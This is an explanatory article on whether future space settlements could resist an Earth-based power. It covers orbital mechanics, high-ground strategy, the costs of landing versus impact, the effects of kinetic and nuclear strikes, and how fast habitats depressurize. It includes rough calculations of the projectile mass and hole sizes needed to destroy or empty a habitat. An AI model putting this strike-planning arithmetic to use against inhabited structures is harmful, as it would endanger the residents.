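# Could Space Settlements Resist a Military Power Based on Earth?

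## Distances, orbits and plans for settlement

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities on the Moon, on Mars, or in the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. Its advocates usually argue that it would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth and profit from minerals in space. Some add that people who live far enough away might be out of reach of governments on Earth.

The political reason for settlement depends on whether a power on Earth could still reach people who leave to escape it, and make them obey. That power might be a state, an alliance or another actor that has come to control Earth's industry and launch sites and has advanced AI. No off-Earth settlement exists, so no one has ever attacked or defended one. Part of the answer follows from physics, since gravity and distance are the same for everybody. The rest depends on engineering data, Cold War military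 plans, strategic theory and argued scenarios, which support much less confident conclusions.

### What an attacker may want

Whether a settlement can resist depends a good deal on what the power on Earth wants. It may want to coerce the settlers while leaving the settlement running, such as by making them pay a tax, hand over a fugitive or accept a governor. It may want to disable the settlement by stopping a particular activity, such as launching cargo or running a large computing plant, without killing the residents. It may want to capture the settlement intact, with its machines working and its people alive, or it may want to destroy it.

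Destroying a settlement requires the least from an attacker, because a projectile that only has to hit something does not have to slow down, carry a crew or return. Capture is the most demanding goal, since troops or robots have to brake, land, enter airtight buildings without wrecking what they came to take, and then hold the place. Disabling a settlement takes accuracy, and it may take repeated attacks because settlers can make repairs. Coercion may not require an attack. A power that ships the settlement's spare parts can stop shipping them, and a power that could destroy the settlement can threaten to do so. That threat works only if the settlers believe it, and a power that values what the settlement produces has a reason not to carry it out.

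Settlers can therefore stop an attacker from achieving one aim but not another. A well-armed town deep under the lunar surface might be hopeless to capture, yet still give in within a year because it lacked a few valves and medicines.

Few people have written about any of this. One is Janne Korhonen, a Finnish economics student described in Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*. He argued in 2013 that even a vastly superior alien attacker would run a grave risk unless it were certain of wiping out its victims, because survivors can learn and retaliate. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argued that space habitats are so fragile that mutual vulnerability might keep the peace between worlds, while Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter pointed out that Earth is vulnerable too. The article suggests that distance and the energy required would make a full assault hard,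 so the two sides would probably resort to coercion, in the sense above, by cutting supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming radio signals until one of them gave up. Cockell's point about fragility applies mainly to destroying a habitat, and doesn't settle whether anyone could take one over.

### Gravity wells and the rocket equation

Every planet or moon has a gravity well, the region that a craft must spend energy to climb out of. The usual measure of its depth is escape velocity, the speed at which an object must leave the surface to coast away and never fall back, ignoring air resistance. *Moon Fact Sheet* (Williams, 2006), a NASA reference table, listed 11.2 km/s for Earth and 2.38 km/s for the Moon. Energy grows with the square of speed, so lifting a kilogram out of Earth's well takes roughly 63 megajoules, about 22 times the 2.8 megajoules needed to lift it out of the Moon's.

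Mission planners do their accounts in delta-v, the total change of speed that a manoeuvre or journey requires, in km/s. Every engine burn adds to the total, whether it speeds the craft up or slows it down. Delta-v is expensive because a rocket carries its propellant along and burns much of it just to move the rest. The rocket equation expresses this:

mass ratio = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass before the burn divided by its mass afterwards, e is about 2.718, and the exhaust speed is how fast the gas leaves the engine, roughly 3.6 km/s for a modern methane engine. A rocket leaving the Moon for good needs 2.4 km/s, which gives a mass ratio of about 1.95, so about half of its launch mass is propellant. Leaving Earth at 11.2 km/s gives a ratio of 22, so more than 95% of the launch mass is propellant, even without counting air drag and the fuel the rocket burns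 to hold itself up while it climbs. For Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, the ratio is only 1.15. Doubling the delta-v squares the mass ratio, which is why engineers try to save even tenths of a kilometre per second.

A shallow well does not make a place easy to reach from Earth. By ordinary orbital arithmetic, a craft already in low Earth orbit needs about 3.1 km/s to set off for the Moon and about 3.6 km/s to set off for Mars. The two departures cost nearly the same, although Mars even at its nearest is more than 140 times as far away. Arrival is another matter. Mars has enough atmosphere to do most of the braking. The Moon has practically none, so a lander has to spend about 2.5 km/s more on its engines. Ceres is the hardest of the three in spite of its tiny gravity: about 4.9 km/s to set off, and about 4.9 km/s again at the far end to match its motion around the Sun and land.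 (These figures treat the orbits as circles in a single plane. The orbit of Ceres tilts by more than ten degrees, so a real flight usually costs more.)

Whether an attacker needs the braking burn depends on which of the four aims it is pursuing. It must carry propellant for the burn if it wants to capture a settlement on Ceres, but not if it only wants to hit the settlement.

### Transfer orbits, launch windows and light delay

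A spacecraft travelling to another planet fires its engines briefly, coasts for months along a transfer orbit (the path around the Sun or Earth that carries a craft from one body to another), and slows down on arrival by firing them again or using the planet's atmosphere. The path that needs the least energy is the Hohmann transfer, half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the target's orbit at the other.

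*Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, a high school lesson from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates when to launch a craft to Mars using Kepler's third law, by which the square of an orbit's period in years equals the cube of its average radius in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. Mars orbits at 1.52 AU, so an ellipse from Earth's orbit to that of Mars has an average radius of 1.26 AU and a period of about 517 days. The craft travels half of the ellipse in about 259 days and arrives on the opposite side of the Sun, 180 degrees from where it started. Mars moves 136 degrees in that time, so it has to be 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch for the craft to meet it.

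A launch window is the recurring period when two bodies are in the right positions for a trip between them. Windows to Mars come about every 26 months (Mars Society of Canada, 2021). For Ceres, at 2.77 AU, the same method gives an ellipse with an average radius of about 1.89 AU and a trip of 1.3 years. Although Ceres is farther away than Mars, its windows come more often, about every 15 months, because it moves more slowly and Earth laps it sooner. Mars moves at closer to Earth's speed, so Earth needs more than two years to lap it.

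| Body | Escape velocity | Typical low-energy trip from Earth | Interval between launch windows | One-way light delay from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | about 3 days | almost continuous | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 5.0 km/s | about 260 days | about 26 months | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Ceres (asteroid belt) | 0.5 km/s | about 1.3 years | about 15 months | roughly 13 to 33 minutes |
| Earth, for comparison | 11.2 km/s | – | – | – |

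A cargo flight to the Moon with few constraints can leave on most days, but a particular mission may have to wait. Before Artemis II, the flight that took a crew around the Moon in 2026, SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026) reported four launch opportunities between April 1 and April 6 and then none until April 30. Even a Moon mission with tight constraints therefore waits weeks, while a Mars mission may wait two years.

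The travel times in the table assume a route that saves fuel. A craft that leaves low Earth orbit with a burn of 8.8 km/s instead of 3.6 km/s can cross the orbit of Mars after about 70 days, but it arrives far too fast to land gently. With the methane engine from the earlier example, the faster trip also raises the mass ratio from 2.7 to about 11. Supply ships would rarely fly that way, but an attacker might if it had plenty of cheap launches and did not need its craft to stop at Mars. An attacker could also launch outside the usual windows at a higher cost, so settlers on Mars could not safely assume that the months between windows would be free of attacks.

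Light delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between two places, and no amount of spending can reduce it. An operator on Earth who sends a command to a machine on the Moon sees the result about 2.6 seconds later, which is awkward but workable for remote control. The same round trip takes between 6 and 44 minutes near Mars and can exceed an hour near Ceres. At those distances, commanders on Earth could still set the goals of an operation, but people or software at the site would have to make every quick decision.

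### Plans for settlement in late 2026

No permanent community exists off Earth, let alone a self-sufficient one. The most advanced government plan is NASA's Moon Base, an outpost near the lunar south pole that the agency announced on March 24, 2026. NASA's *Moon Base* page divides the work into three phases. Robots are to explore the area and test equipment until 2029. Between 2029 and 2032, NASA wants to install early power, cargo and communications systems. After 2032, it plans to assemble an outpost where astronauts live for extended periods. SpacePolicyOnline put the cost at $10 billion per phase, with $20 billion of spending over the next seven years.

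The base is small by cargo mass. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Life on the moon?* listed 4,000 kg of payload for the first phase, 60,000 kg for the second and 150,000 kg for the third, delivered in 71 landings. The total is about half the mass of the International Space Station. NASA expects "routine crew rotations" in the third phase, according to Dezeen's *NASA says “living and working on the moon will become reality”*, so the outpost would be a base whose crew goes home, not a settlement. The difference matters militarily because rotating crews have occupied the space station for more than 25 years without making it a refuge from the governments that supply it.

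The dates may slip. NASA still aims to land astronauts in 2028, but as of October it had not chosen between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers, as CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reported. In May a Blue Origin rocket exploded during an engine test and heavily damaged the Florida launch site the company needs for its cargo lander. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) reported that NASA was looking at other options in case the repairs take too long. Two earlier American programmes to return to the Moon, begun in 1989 and 2004, ran out of money. China plans to land its own astronauts by 2030.

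In the filing for its 2026 stock market listing, SpaceX described factories on the Moon that would build AI satellites from lunar material, and a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches cargo off an airless body without rockets. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, noted that the chips would still come from Earth. Such a settlement could be rich and have impressive industry, yet depend on a power on Earth for the one part it could not make. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Revealed the 100-Year Plan for Its Business* (2026), SpaceX stated in the same filing that an established human presence on the Moon, transport to Mars and manufacturing on either body do not exist today.

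Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is more hopeful. He expected to carry up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted the figure was rather outrageous given that only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, 2026). In February 2026 he moved SpaceX's priority from Mars to a lunar city, which he thought might take less than 10 years to build, against more than 20 for one on Mars. By December he was hoping to land Starship, the company's giant rocket, on the Moon in late 2028 and without a crew on Mars in five to six years (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026). Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026 and released a load of satellites, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (Scripps News, *SpaceX's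 supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026).

Mars is much further from having residents. Settling it would require moving millions of tons of cargo, according to Fortune (2026). That is thousands of times what NASA plans to land on the Moon in all three phases. Estimates of when Mars might be settled range from several decades from now to never.

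## What the high ground is in space

On land, high ground is a hill or ridge from which soldiers can see farther and shoot more easily than the people below. In space, it is a position from which striking an opponent involves less energy, time or risk than striking back does for the opponent. Leaving Earth takes far more energy than leaving the Moon, so settlers on the Moon might seem to hold the high ground over Earth.

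### The argument for height

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, made the classic case for the high ground in space in his 1981 book *Confrontation in Space*. Dolman's *Astropolitik* (2002) summarised it as an advantage in energy and manoeuvre. A projectile sent down a gravity well gains speed and hits harder, while one fired upwards slows. A craft higher in the well also has more time to see an attack coming and react. Stine concluded that the best positions are places where a craft isn't pulled down any well. Dolman's candidates were the Lagrange points, five places where a small craft can keep the same position relative to both Earth and the Moon with little or no fuel.

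Dolman taught strategy at a US Air Force school, and his own theory put the most important position much lower. He borrowed from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval strategist who argued that a fleet could dominate trade by holding a few narrow passages instead of patrolling whole oceans. For Dolman, the first such passage is low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, because everything that leaves Earth has to go through it. *Critical astropolitics*, by Havercroft and Duvall, opens with his maxim that "who controls low-earth orbit controls near-Earth space", and ultimately Earth itself. He wanted the United States to leave the existing space treaty regime and seize military control of low Earth orbit, according to The Space Review's review of his book. Burris (2013), a US Air Force major, called the idea a "disquieting nostrum".

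The disagreement matters to settlers. If Stine is right, the advantage lies out near the Moon, but if Dolman is right, it lies just above the atmosphere, within easy reach of a terrestrial power (a hostile power that controls Earth's industry and launch sites). Dolman even wrote that control of the space around Earth guarantees long-term control of everything beyond. That seems plausible as long as everything beyond comes from Earth, but a settlement that built its own spacecraft would not need to send them through low Earth orbit.

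### Where the metaphor fails

Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of international relations, is the best-known critic of the high ground idea. Bowen (2022) argued in *7 Principles of Space Warfare* that commanding space does not mean commanding Earth, and that winning a battle in orbit need not decide a war. Satellites mostly help armies by carrying messages, taking pictures and sending navigation signals. He compared Earth orbit to a coastline, where forces on land and at sea support and threaten each other.

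Bowen's argument is about states on Earth and applies only partly to settlers. A country on Earth that lost every satellite would still have air, farms and factories. A settlement may depend on spare parts and medicine shipped through the space around it, so an enemy that commanded that space would have much more power over it. Bowen also wrote that every spacefaring state is based on Earth and judges events in space by their effect on Earth, but an independent settlement would be the first exception.

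The metaphor has physical problems too. An object released from a satellite stays in orbit beside it, whereas a boulder pushed off a hill rolls down. To drop something on Earth from geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, an attacker first has to cancel about 1.5 km/s of its sideways speed. Shooting upwards is also easier than the image of a hill suggests. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Such a missile only has to get in the satellite's way, because the satellite's own motion causes most of the damage. By a simple calculation that ignores air resistance, an object needs about 3.7 km/s to coast straight up to 800 km, half the speed of a satellite at that height.

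Stine's advantage in time does hold for satellites around Earth. A missile from the ground can reach low orbit in minutes but needs hours to reach geostationary orbit. The Space Review's *Strategic geographical points in outer space* therefore described low orbit as the most vulnerable part of Earth's gravity well and geostationary orbit as a relatively low-threat area. Between Earth and the Moon, the advantage mostly disappears. An unpowered trip down takes as long as the same trip up, about three days, so both sides have the same time to react if they see the launch.

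### What it costs to leave

The energy needed to lift one kilogram out of a gravity well is half the square of the escape velocity. With speed in km/s, the answer comes out in megajoules (MJ):

energy per kilogram = (escape velocity)² / 2

This gives the 63 MJ for Earth and 2.8 MJ for the Moon mentioned earlier, about 13 MJ for Mars, and 0.13 MJ for Ceres. On this measure, the Moon and Mars are both well above Earth.

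Dolman wrote that Earth's gravity well is 22 times deeper than the Moon's, which is the right figure for energy. The Space Review's *Changing the decor in the theater of space warfare* called the Moon's well "six times smaller", but six is the ratio of the two bodies' surface gravity. A well's depth equals surface gravity multiplied by radius, and the Moon's radius is also little more than a quarter of Earth's.

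The same contrast appears in a projectile's energy on arrival. A kilogram thrown from Earth's surface to the Moon starts with at least 61 MJ and hits the ground with about 3 MJ, while a kilogram thrown from the Moon to Earth starts with about 3 MJ and reaches the top of the atmosphere with about 61 MJ. The energy advantage that Stine described is therefore real.

The energy advantage of the high ground is also easy to overrate. 63 MJ is about 17 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity. Launches cost far more because someone has to build the rocket, make the propellant and run the launch site, and nearly all of the industry that can do this is on Earth. *Strategic geographical points in outer space* counts 4,084 satellites in space in April 2021, 3,328 of them in low Earth orbit. NASA's whole Moon Base plan would land about 214 tonnes of cargo. Until settlers can make propellant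 and spacecraft in quantity, they cannot carry out the launches on which their shallow gravity well would save energy.

### Forces already in orbit

In the comparison so far, both sides start on the ground. But an Earth-based power can lift its forces into low Earth orbit years before a crisis, a few tonnes at a time, and so complete most of the climb in advance. Dolman himself noted that going from low Earth orbit to lunar orbit takes 4.1 km/s, less than half the effort of reaching low Earth orbit from the ground.

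The table gives the delta-v needed to send an object that does not brake on arrival. The figures come from the same simplified orbits as in the previous section, and leave out air drag and the propellant a rocket burns to hold itself up against gravity.

| Settlement | Earth's surface to settlement | Low Earth orbit to settlement | Settlement's surface to Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 11.1 km/s | 3.1 km/s | 2.5 km/s |
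| Mars | 11.6 km/s | 3.6 km/s | 5.7 km/s |
| Ceres | 12.9 km/s | 4.9 km/s | 4.9 km/s |

Settlements on the Moon, Mars and Ceres all hold the high ground against an enemy on Earth's surface. Once the enemy is in low Earth orbit, the Moon keeps only a small advantage and Ceres is level with the enemy. Mars loses its advantage because its settlers, unlike the attacker, have to climb out of a moderately deep gravity well.

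Settlers could also put forces in orbit in advance, if they had the industry. A craft circling Earth at the Moon's distance, but well away from the Moon, needs to change its velocity by only about 0.8 km/s to fall to Earth. So height benefits whichever side can keep working machines up there, supply them with propellant and replace them when they fail. For some time, that would almost certainly be the power on Earth.

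The Moon's shallow gravity well could even make a settlement there more attractive to an attacker. Dolman pointed out that sending a spacecraft from the Moon to Mars takes much less delta-v than sending it from Earth to the Moon. A craft leaving the lunar surface for Mars needs about 3.3 km/s. A power based on Earth that captured a lunar settlement with a working propellant plant would gain a base from which it could threaten Mars with relatively little delta-v.

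### The orbits above a settlement

Every settlement has its own high ground in the orbits directly above it. The main advantage of attacking from there is that weapons arrive sooner. A projectile from Earth takes days to reach the Moon and months to reach Mars, but one released from a low orbit around either body can reach the surface in less than an hour.

The settlers are closer to these orbits than anyone else. Reaching low lunar orbit takes about 1.8 km/s from the Moon's surface, compared with the 4.1 km/s Dolman gives from low Earth orbit. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s, typical of a methane vacuum engine, the settlers would need about 1.6 tonnes on the ground for each tonne they put in lunar orbit. The terrestrial power would need about 3 tonnes in low Earth orbit to do the same. That difference is too small to outweigh a large lead in industry.

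An attacker in low lunar orbit would also be exposed to fire from the surface. An object launched straight up from the Moon at about 0.6 km/s reaches a height of 100 km, where an orbiting craft could hit it at about 1.6 km/s. Higher orbits are safer from the ground, but an attack from them takes longer. Bowen's coastline analogy fits this situation better than the high-ground analogy, since each side can hurt the other at short range.

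States on Earth have been able to reach such positions for years. China's Chang'e 2 probe, launched in 2010, orbited the Moon and then spent eight months near the Lagrange point beyond its far side before flying past the asteroid Toutatis. Air & Space Magazine's *The Moon’s Role in the New U.S. Space Force* said the mission showed that China could place a satellite almost anywhere in cislunar space, the space around the Moon and between it and Earth. The article also described a communications satellite that a faulty launch left in a useless orbit in 1998. Engineers swung it around the Moon and back into Earth orbit from above, a direction that military planners had not been watching closely.

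Settlers on Mars can at least predict where an invasion is likely to come from. The engineer Joseph Shoer, in an article quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Physics of Battles in Space*, observed that at any given time only a few routes from Earth to Mars would leave an invading fleet enough fuel to fight on arrival. Defenders could concentrate on those routes. His argument is weaker against weapons that don't need to stop, because an attacker can use the fuel saved to send them faster or along an unusual route.

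### Braking

Ships carrying supplies or troops to a settlement have to brake when they arrive, but a projectile does not. An attacker who only wants to destroy the settlement therefore has an advantage over anyone trying to supply or capture it. A power based on Earth would lose this advantage if it wanted to capture the settlement instead.

On the Moon the difference is large. A craft in low Earth orbit needs about 3.1 km/s to hit the Moon and about 5.9 km/s to land on it softly. (Adding the ideal landing burn of 2.5 km/s gives only 5.6, but a real lander also burns propellant to hold itself up while it descends and picks a spot.) The rocket equation then gives the total mass that has to start from low Earth orbit for each tonne delivered, again with an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s:

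soft landing: e^(5.9 / 3.7) = about 4.9 tonnes

impact: e^(3.1 / 3.7) = about 2.3 tonnes

Landing 10 tonnes of food and spare parts on the Moon takes about 49 tonnes in low Earth orbit. An attacker could use the same 49 tonnes to hit the Moon with 21 tonnes of projectiles. The 49 tonnes includes the cargo or projectiles and the propellant, but not tanks and engines. Counting those would put landing at a greater disadvantage. Soldiers carrying propellant for the trip home would need about 10 tonnes in orbit for every tonne landed, unless they could refuel from the settlement's tanks.

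On Mars the atmosphere does most of the braking. Without it, a lander's engines would have to cancel about 5.7 km/s, and each tonne landed would require about 12 tonnes in low Earth orbit. If the engines have to provide only the last 0.7 km/s, a reasonable guess for a heavy lander, the total change in velocity falls to 4.3 km/s and the starting mass to about 3.2 tonnes, plus a heat shield. Hitting Mars without slowing down takes about 2.6 tonnes, so landing adds about 20% to the starting mass, whereas on the Moon it more than doubles it.

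Ceres has no useful atmosphere and lies much farther out. Landing there takes about 14 tonnes per tonne delivered, while hitting it takes less than 4. By this measure, the asteroid belt is the hardest place to invade and Mars is the easiest, but bringing help from Earth to the belt would be just as hard.

Capturing a settlement is probably harder, relative to destroying it, than a comparison of tonnage suggests. An invading force needs people or robots, vehicles, power, and supplies for as long as it plans to stay. A few tonnes of projectiles might be enough to wreck a settlement if they hit the right places, so the high ground is most useful to a side that only wants to destroy things.

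### Who holds these positions in 2026

No single actor controls Earth's industry and launch sites today, so the terrestrial power is still hypothetical. The United States, China and Russia are racing to develop spacecraft that can attack satellites, and in 2026 the United States became more open about its own.

On September 14, Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, announced that the country has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, reported that no American official had publicly said so before. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, reported that Meink called the statement's wording "very well thought out" and would not add to it.

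According to *There are American weapons in space* (Demarest, 2026), Meink would not tell reporters what the weapons can do, how many there are or whether anyone has tested them, and argued that giving details would not help deterrence. He also did not say whether they are for use against objects in space or on Earth, as Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026) pointed out. Nor did he say whether they do damage by physical impact. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a research group that tracks such weapons, suggested on X that he might mean jammers, which block radio signals and leave no debris. She told Smith's outlet that Russia and China have such jammers and that she assumed the United States did too. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who like Samson was guessing from outside, also thought jammers likely.

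The weapons may be legal, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons.

China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in late October. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cited four unnamed people, one of whom described the weapon as part of a system for hitting satellites with a missile or projectile. The Pentagon confirmed that a test had taken place, but China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of one. It isn't clear what China tested. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) notes that a country can fire a projectile in orbit without hitting anything, and that the Soviet Union had already put an automatic cannon in orbit in the 1970s. In April, the general in charge of US Space Command said that Russia was fielding operational anti-satellite weapons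 in low Earth orbit (Ars Technica, *US Space Command*, 2026).

The United States is also developing interceptors for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system with weapons in orbit. If it builds them in large numbers, low Earth orbit will hold many more armed spacecraft than now, but interceptors made to stop missiles near Earth might not be able to go anywhere else.

None of these governments has announced a weapon near the Moon or Mars. The Chinese test reported by unnamed sources and the Russian weapons described by the US general were in low Earth orbit, Dolman's chokepoint. Meink said the American weapons are in orbit, but he did not say which orbit or whether any of them could reach the Moon. A weapon in low Earth orbit would need another 3.1 km/s to get there.

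## Strikes on a settlement and how pressurized habitats fail

A kinetic strike does its damage through the speed of the projectile, without an explosive. An object that leaves low Earth orbit by the route that needs the least fuel hits the Moon at about 2.5 km/s, with most of that speed coming from the Moon's gravity. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 3 MJ of kinetic energy, less than the 4.2 MJ that a kilogram of TNT releases.

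Projectiles hit Mars harder because it has stronger gravity. They also hit Ceres harder, because Ceres moves around the Sun much faster than a craft arriving from Earth on a low-energy path.

| Target | Impact speed | Energy per kilogram | Compared with TNT | Mass needed to equal 1,000 tonnes of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.5 km/s | about 3 MJ | 0.8 times | about 1,300 tonnes |
| Mars, before air resistance | 5.7 km/s | about 16 MJ | 4 times | about 260 tonnes |
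| Ceres | 4.9 km/s | about 12 MJ | 3 times | about 350 tonnes |

NASA has carried out impacts of this kind. Between 1970 and 1972 it steered five used Apollo rocket stages into the Moon so that seismometers left there by astronauts could record the shaking. Each stage weighed about 14 tonnes, struck with the energy of roughly 11 tonnes of TNT, and left a crater 30 to 40 m wide. A direct hit would destroy a habitat, but a habitat a few hundred metres away would probably be damaged only by flying stones, which travel far on the Moon because no air slows them.

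An inert projectile aimed at the Moon must therefore be either very heavy or very accurate. If all 214 tonnes of cargo in NASA's Moon Base plan crashed, it would hit with the energy of only about 160 tonnes of TNT. That is a large conventional bombardment, but it would not flatten a town spread over several kilometres.

These figures are minimums because they assume the slowest practical flights. A projectile on the 70-day trip to Mars described earlier hits at about 21 km/s, with about 220 MJ per kilogram. Each kilogram of projectile requires about four times as much starting mass in low Earth orbit as on the slow trip, but the same starting mass still delivers more than three times as much energy. With the same burn, a projectile aimed at the Moon hits at about 13 km/s, with 80 MJ per kilogram. An attacker with many cheap launches could use these faster flights to make up for the Moon's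 weak gravity.

The Martian atmosphere offers a little protection. Each square metre of ground has about 160 kg of air above it, compared with about 10 tonnes on Earth. By a rough calculation, a fist-sized stone would lose around half its speed on the way down, while a metre-wide lump of iron would lose almost none.

### What a kinetic strike can damage

*Space Weapons* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a study that the think tank RAND prepared for the US Air Force, is the most careful public assessment of such weapons, but it covers targets on Earth. It describes a metal rod, one metre long and weighing about 100 kg, that would go through about 1.5 m of steel or almost 3 m of stone. Apart from fires and secondary explosions, nearly all the damage would lie along the rod's path, though brittle materials such as concrete would also break away in a narrow cone.

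Preston and colleagues thought kinetic weapons would work well against tall buildings, missile silos, ships and fuel tanks. They considered them unsuitable for runways, deeply buried bunkers and long, low buildings, because the weapons make a narrow hole straight down, which leaves most of such a target working.

A surface habitat is likely to be long and low, but it has air inside and none outside, so a hole that would be a nuisance in a warehouse on Earth can force everyone out. The RAND study notes that hot metal from the rod burns when it meets air inside a target, much like an explosive charge. In a sealed room, the heat and smoke can escape only through the new hole.

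Projectiles for use on Earth have to be slender and fall steeply to keep their speed through the atmosphere. Neither is necessary on an airless body, so a rock or a worn-out rocket stage arrives as fast as a purpose-built weapon, but it is still difficult to guide to a particular building. The Moon has no air to carry a blast wave, so a projectile that lands 50 m from a habitat there does much less harm than a bomb of the same energy would do at that distance on Earth.

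An attacker could also deliver ordinary explosives. Preston and colleagues found that these could reach more deeply buried targets than fast rods and could direct their force outwards. But explosives that have to arrive slowly need a braking burn, which takes a lot of propellant on the Moon.

### Nuclear explosions without air

A one-megaton nuclear weapon releases as much energy as 1.3 million tonnes of inert projectiles hitting the Moon at 2.5 km/s. That is about 3,000 times the mass of the International Space Station. An attacker with nuclear weapons therefore needs to launch far less mass and can aim somewhat less precisely.

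On Earth, a nuclear explosion does much of its harm through the air. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *what affects effects* lists the shock wave, burns from heat, an initial burst of radiation, and fallout, which is radioactive dirt and bomb debris that the explosion sweeps into the air. Space has almost no air to carry a shock wave or form a fireball. Most of the energy leaves as gamma rays and X-rays, which can travel very far, as Scientific American's *What Happens if a Nuclear Weapon Goes Off in Space?* explains.

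*Military Implications of an SPS*, a study of threats to satellites that would collect solar power for use on Earth, estimates that X-rays and gamma rays carry 60 to 90% of the explosion's energy. Their intensity falls with the square of the distance. A surface facing a one-megaton explosion 10 km away would receive about 2.5 MJ per square metre, as much as from half an hour of sunlight in space, but within about a millionth of a second. At 100 km, it would receive a hundredth of that.

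A surface that absorbs so much energy at once heats faster than it can expand, and the resulting stress cracks it or blows off its outer layer. The same study also describes how radiation briefly makes semiconductors conduct far more than they should, causing a surge of current that can destroy a circuit. A satellite close enough to be damaged by blast would already have failed from radiation. The same would be true of solar panels and antennas on the lunar surface.

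The electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a whole region of Earth forms when gamma rays collide with molecules in the atmosphere. It would not form this way on the Moon, which has no such atmosphere, but radiation that strikes equipment directly can still induce currents in it. Predictions of these effects are rough. Aerospace America quotes a 2010 paper in which a US defence agency called parts of the physics "imprecisely known".

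People underground are much safer from the radiation. A few metres of soil stop nearly all the X-rays and gamma rays. A ridge or the horizon also protects whatever lies behind it, since there is no air to scatter radiation around them. The main danger to people underground is ground shock. An explosion at the surface vaporizes soil and pushes against the ground, which sends a shock wave into the rock. The wave can crack walls, break pipes and pull joints apart far outside the crater.

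Vibrations fade slowly in the Moon's dry rock. Seismometers recorded shaking from the impacts of the Apollo rocket stages for more than an hour, although at that distance it was far too weak to damage a building. Loose soil near the surface absorbs shocks better than solid rock does. Nobody has tested a sealed habitat close to a nuclear explosion, so it is uncertain how one would fare.

Radioactive soil thrown up by an explosion on the Moon would fly in an arc and land, rather than drift on the wind for days as fallout can on Earth. Residents would have to clear it or avoid the area. On Mars, the thin air would absorb some of the X-rays and produce a weak blast, and dust storms could later move the fallout.

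### How fast the air escapes

The usual picture of a punctured habitat is of air rushing out within seconds. For most holes the process is much slower. Air leaving through a hole into a vacuum cannot go faster than the speed of sound at the opening, and it thins out as it accelerates. The outflow is equal to about 200 m³ of room air per second for each square metre of hole. As the pressure drops, less air leaves each second, so the pressure falls along an exponential curve. The time it takes to reach 37% of its starting value is

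time = V / (200 m/s × A)

where V is the volume of the habitat and A is the area of the hole. The figure of 37% is 1/e, with the same e as in the rocket equation. At that point the air is about as thin as just below 8,000 m on a mountain, and a person without extra oxygen would pass out within minutes. People are in trouble earlier than that, so the table also gives the time until the air is as thin as at 5,000 m, where newcomers feel ill but can usually still work.

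| Volume | Hole | Air as thin as at 5,000 m | Pressure at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m³ | 1 cm wide | about 11 hours | about 18 hours |
| 1,000 m³ | 10 cm wide | about 7 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| 1,000,000 m³ | 1 m² in area | about 53 minutes | about 83 minutes |

The first volume is about that of the whole International Space Station. The last might house 5,000 people with 200 m³ each. Large volumes leak slowly because a building twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much air, while a given projectile makes the same hole in it. (The formula assumes a clean hole and a constant temperature. A ragged hole usually passes less air.)

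Residents would have time to act in most of these cases. They could patch a hole from the inside, where air pressure would hold the patch in place. The pressure exerts less than 1 kg of force on a patch over a 1 cm hole, about 80 kg over a 10 cm hole, and ten tonnes over a hole of one square metre, so a patch for the largest hole must be strong. The escaping air would not drag people across a room. Five metres from the one-square-metre hole, the draught is little more than 1 m/s, a light breeze.

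Charles Cockell warned that a large enough hole in a dome could kill thousands, as Nautilus reported. By the formula, an attacker would need to open a hole of about 12 m² to remove half the air from a million cubic metres in five minutes, before most people could reach shelter. A used rocket stage or a nuclear weapon could do that, but a single small projectile wouldn't do it directly.

A smaller hit can still be fatal if the hole grows. Air at normal pressure pushes outward with a force of about ten tonnes per square metre. A dome holding a million cubic metres would be about 156 m wide, and the air inside would push up on it with a force equal to the weight of about 200,000 tonnes on Earth. If a puncture starts a tear that runs through the material, the leak formula no longer applies, because the whole roof may come off. The choice of material matters as much as the volume. Builders can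 divide the shell into panels or run strong cables through it, so that a tear stops at the next panel edge or cable.

### Damage to spacecraft in 2025 and 2026

No one has attacked a space habitat, but two recent incidents show how crews cope with small amounts of damage. On the International Space Station, a small tunnel at the end of the Russian Zvezda module has had cracks since 2019, according to NASA (2026). The tunnel leads to a docking port for cargo ships. At one point the leak reached 1.7 kg of air a day, and NASA's auditors rated it the highest safety risk on the station (Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026)). By the leak formula, a round hole about 0.3 mm wide would leak air at the same rate.

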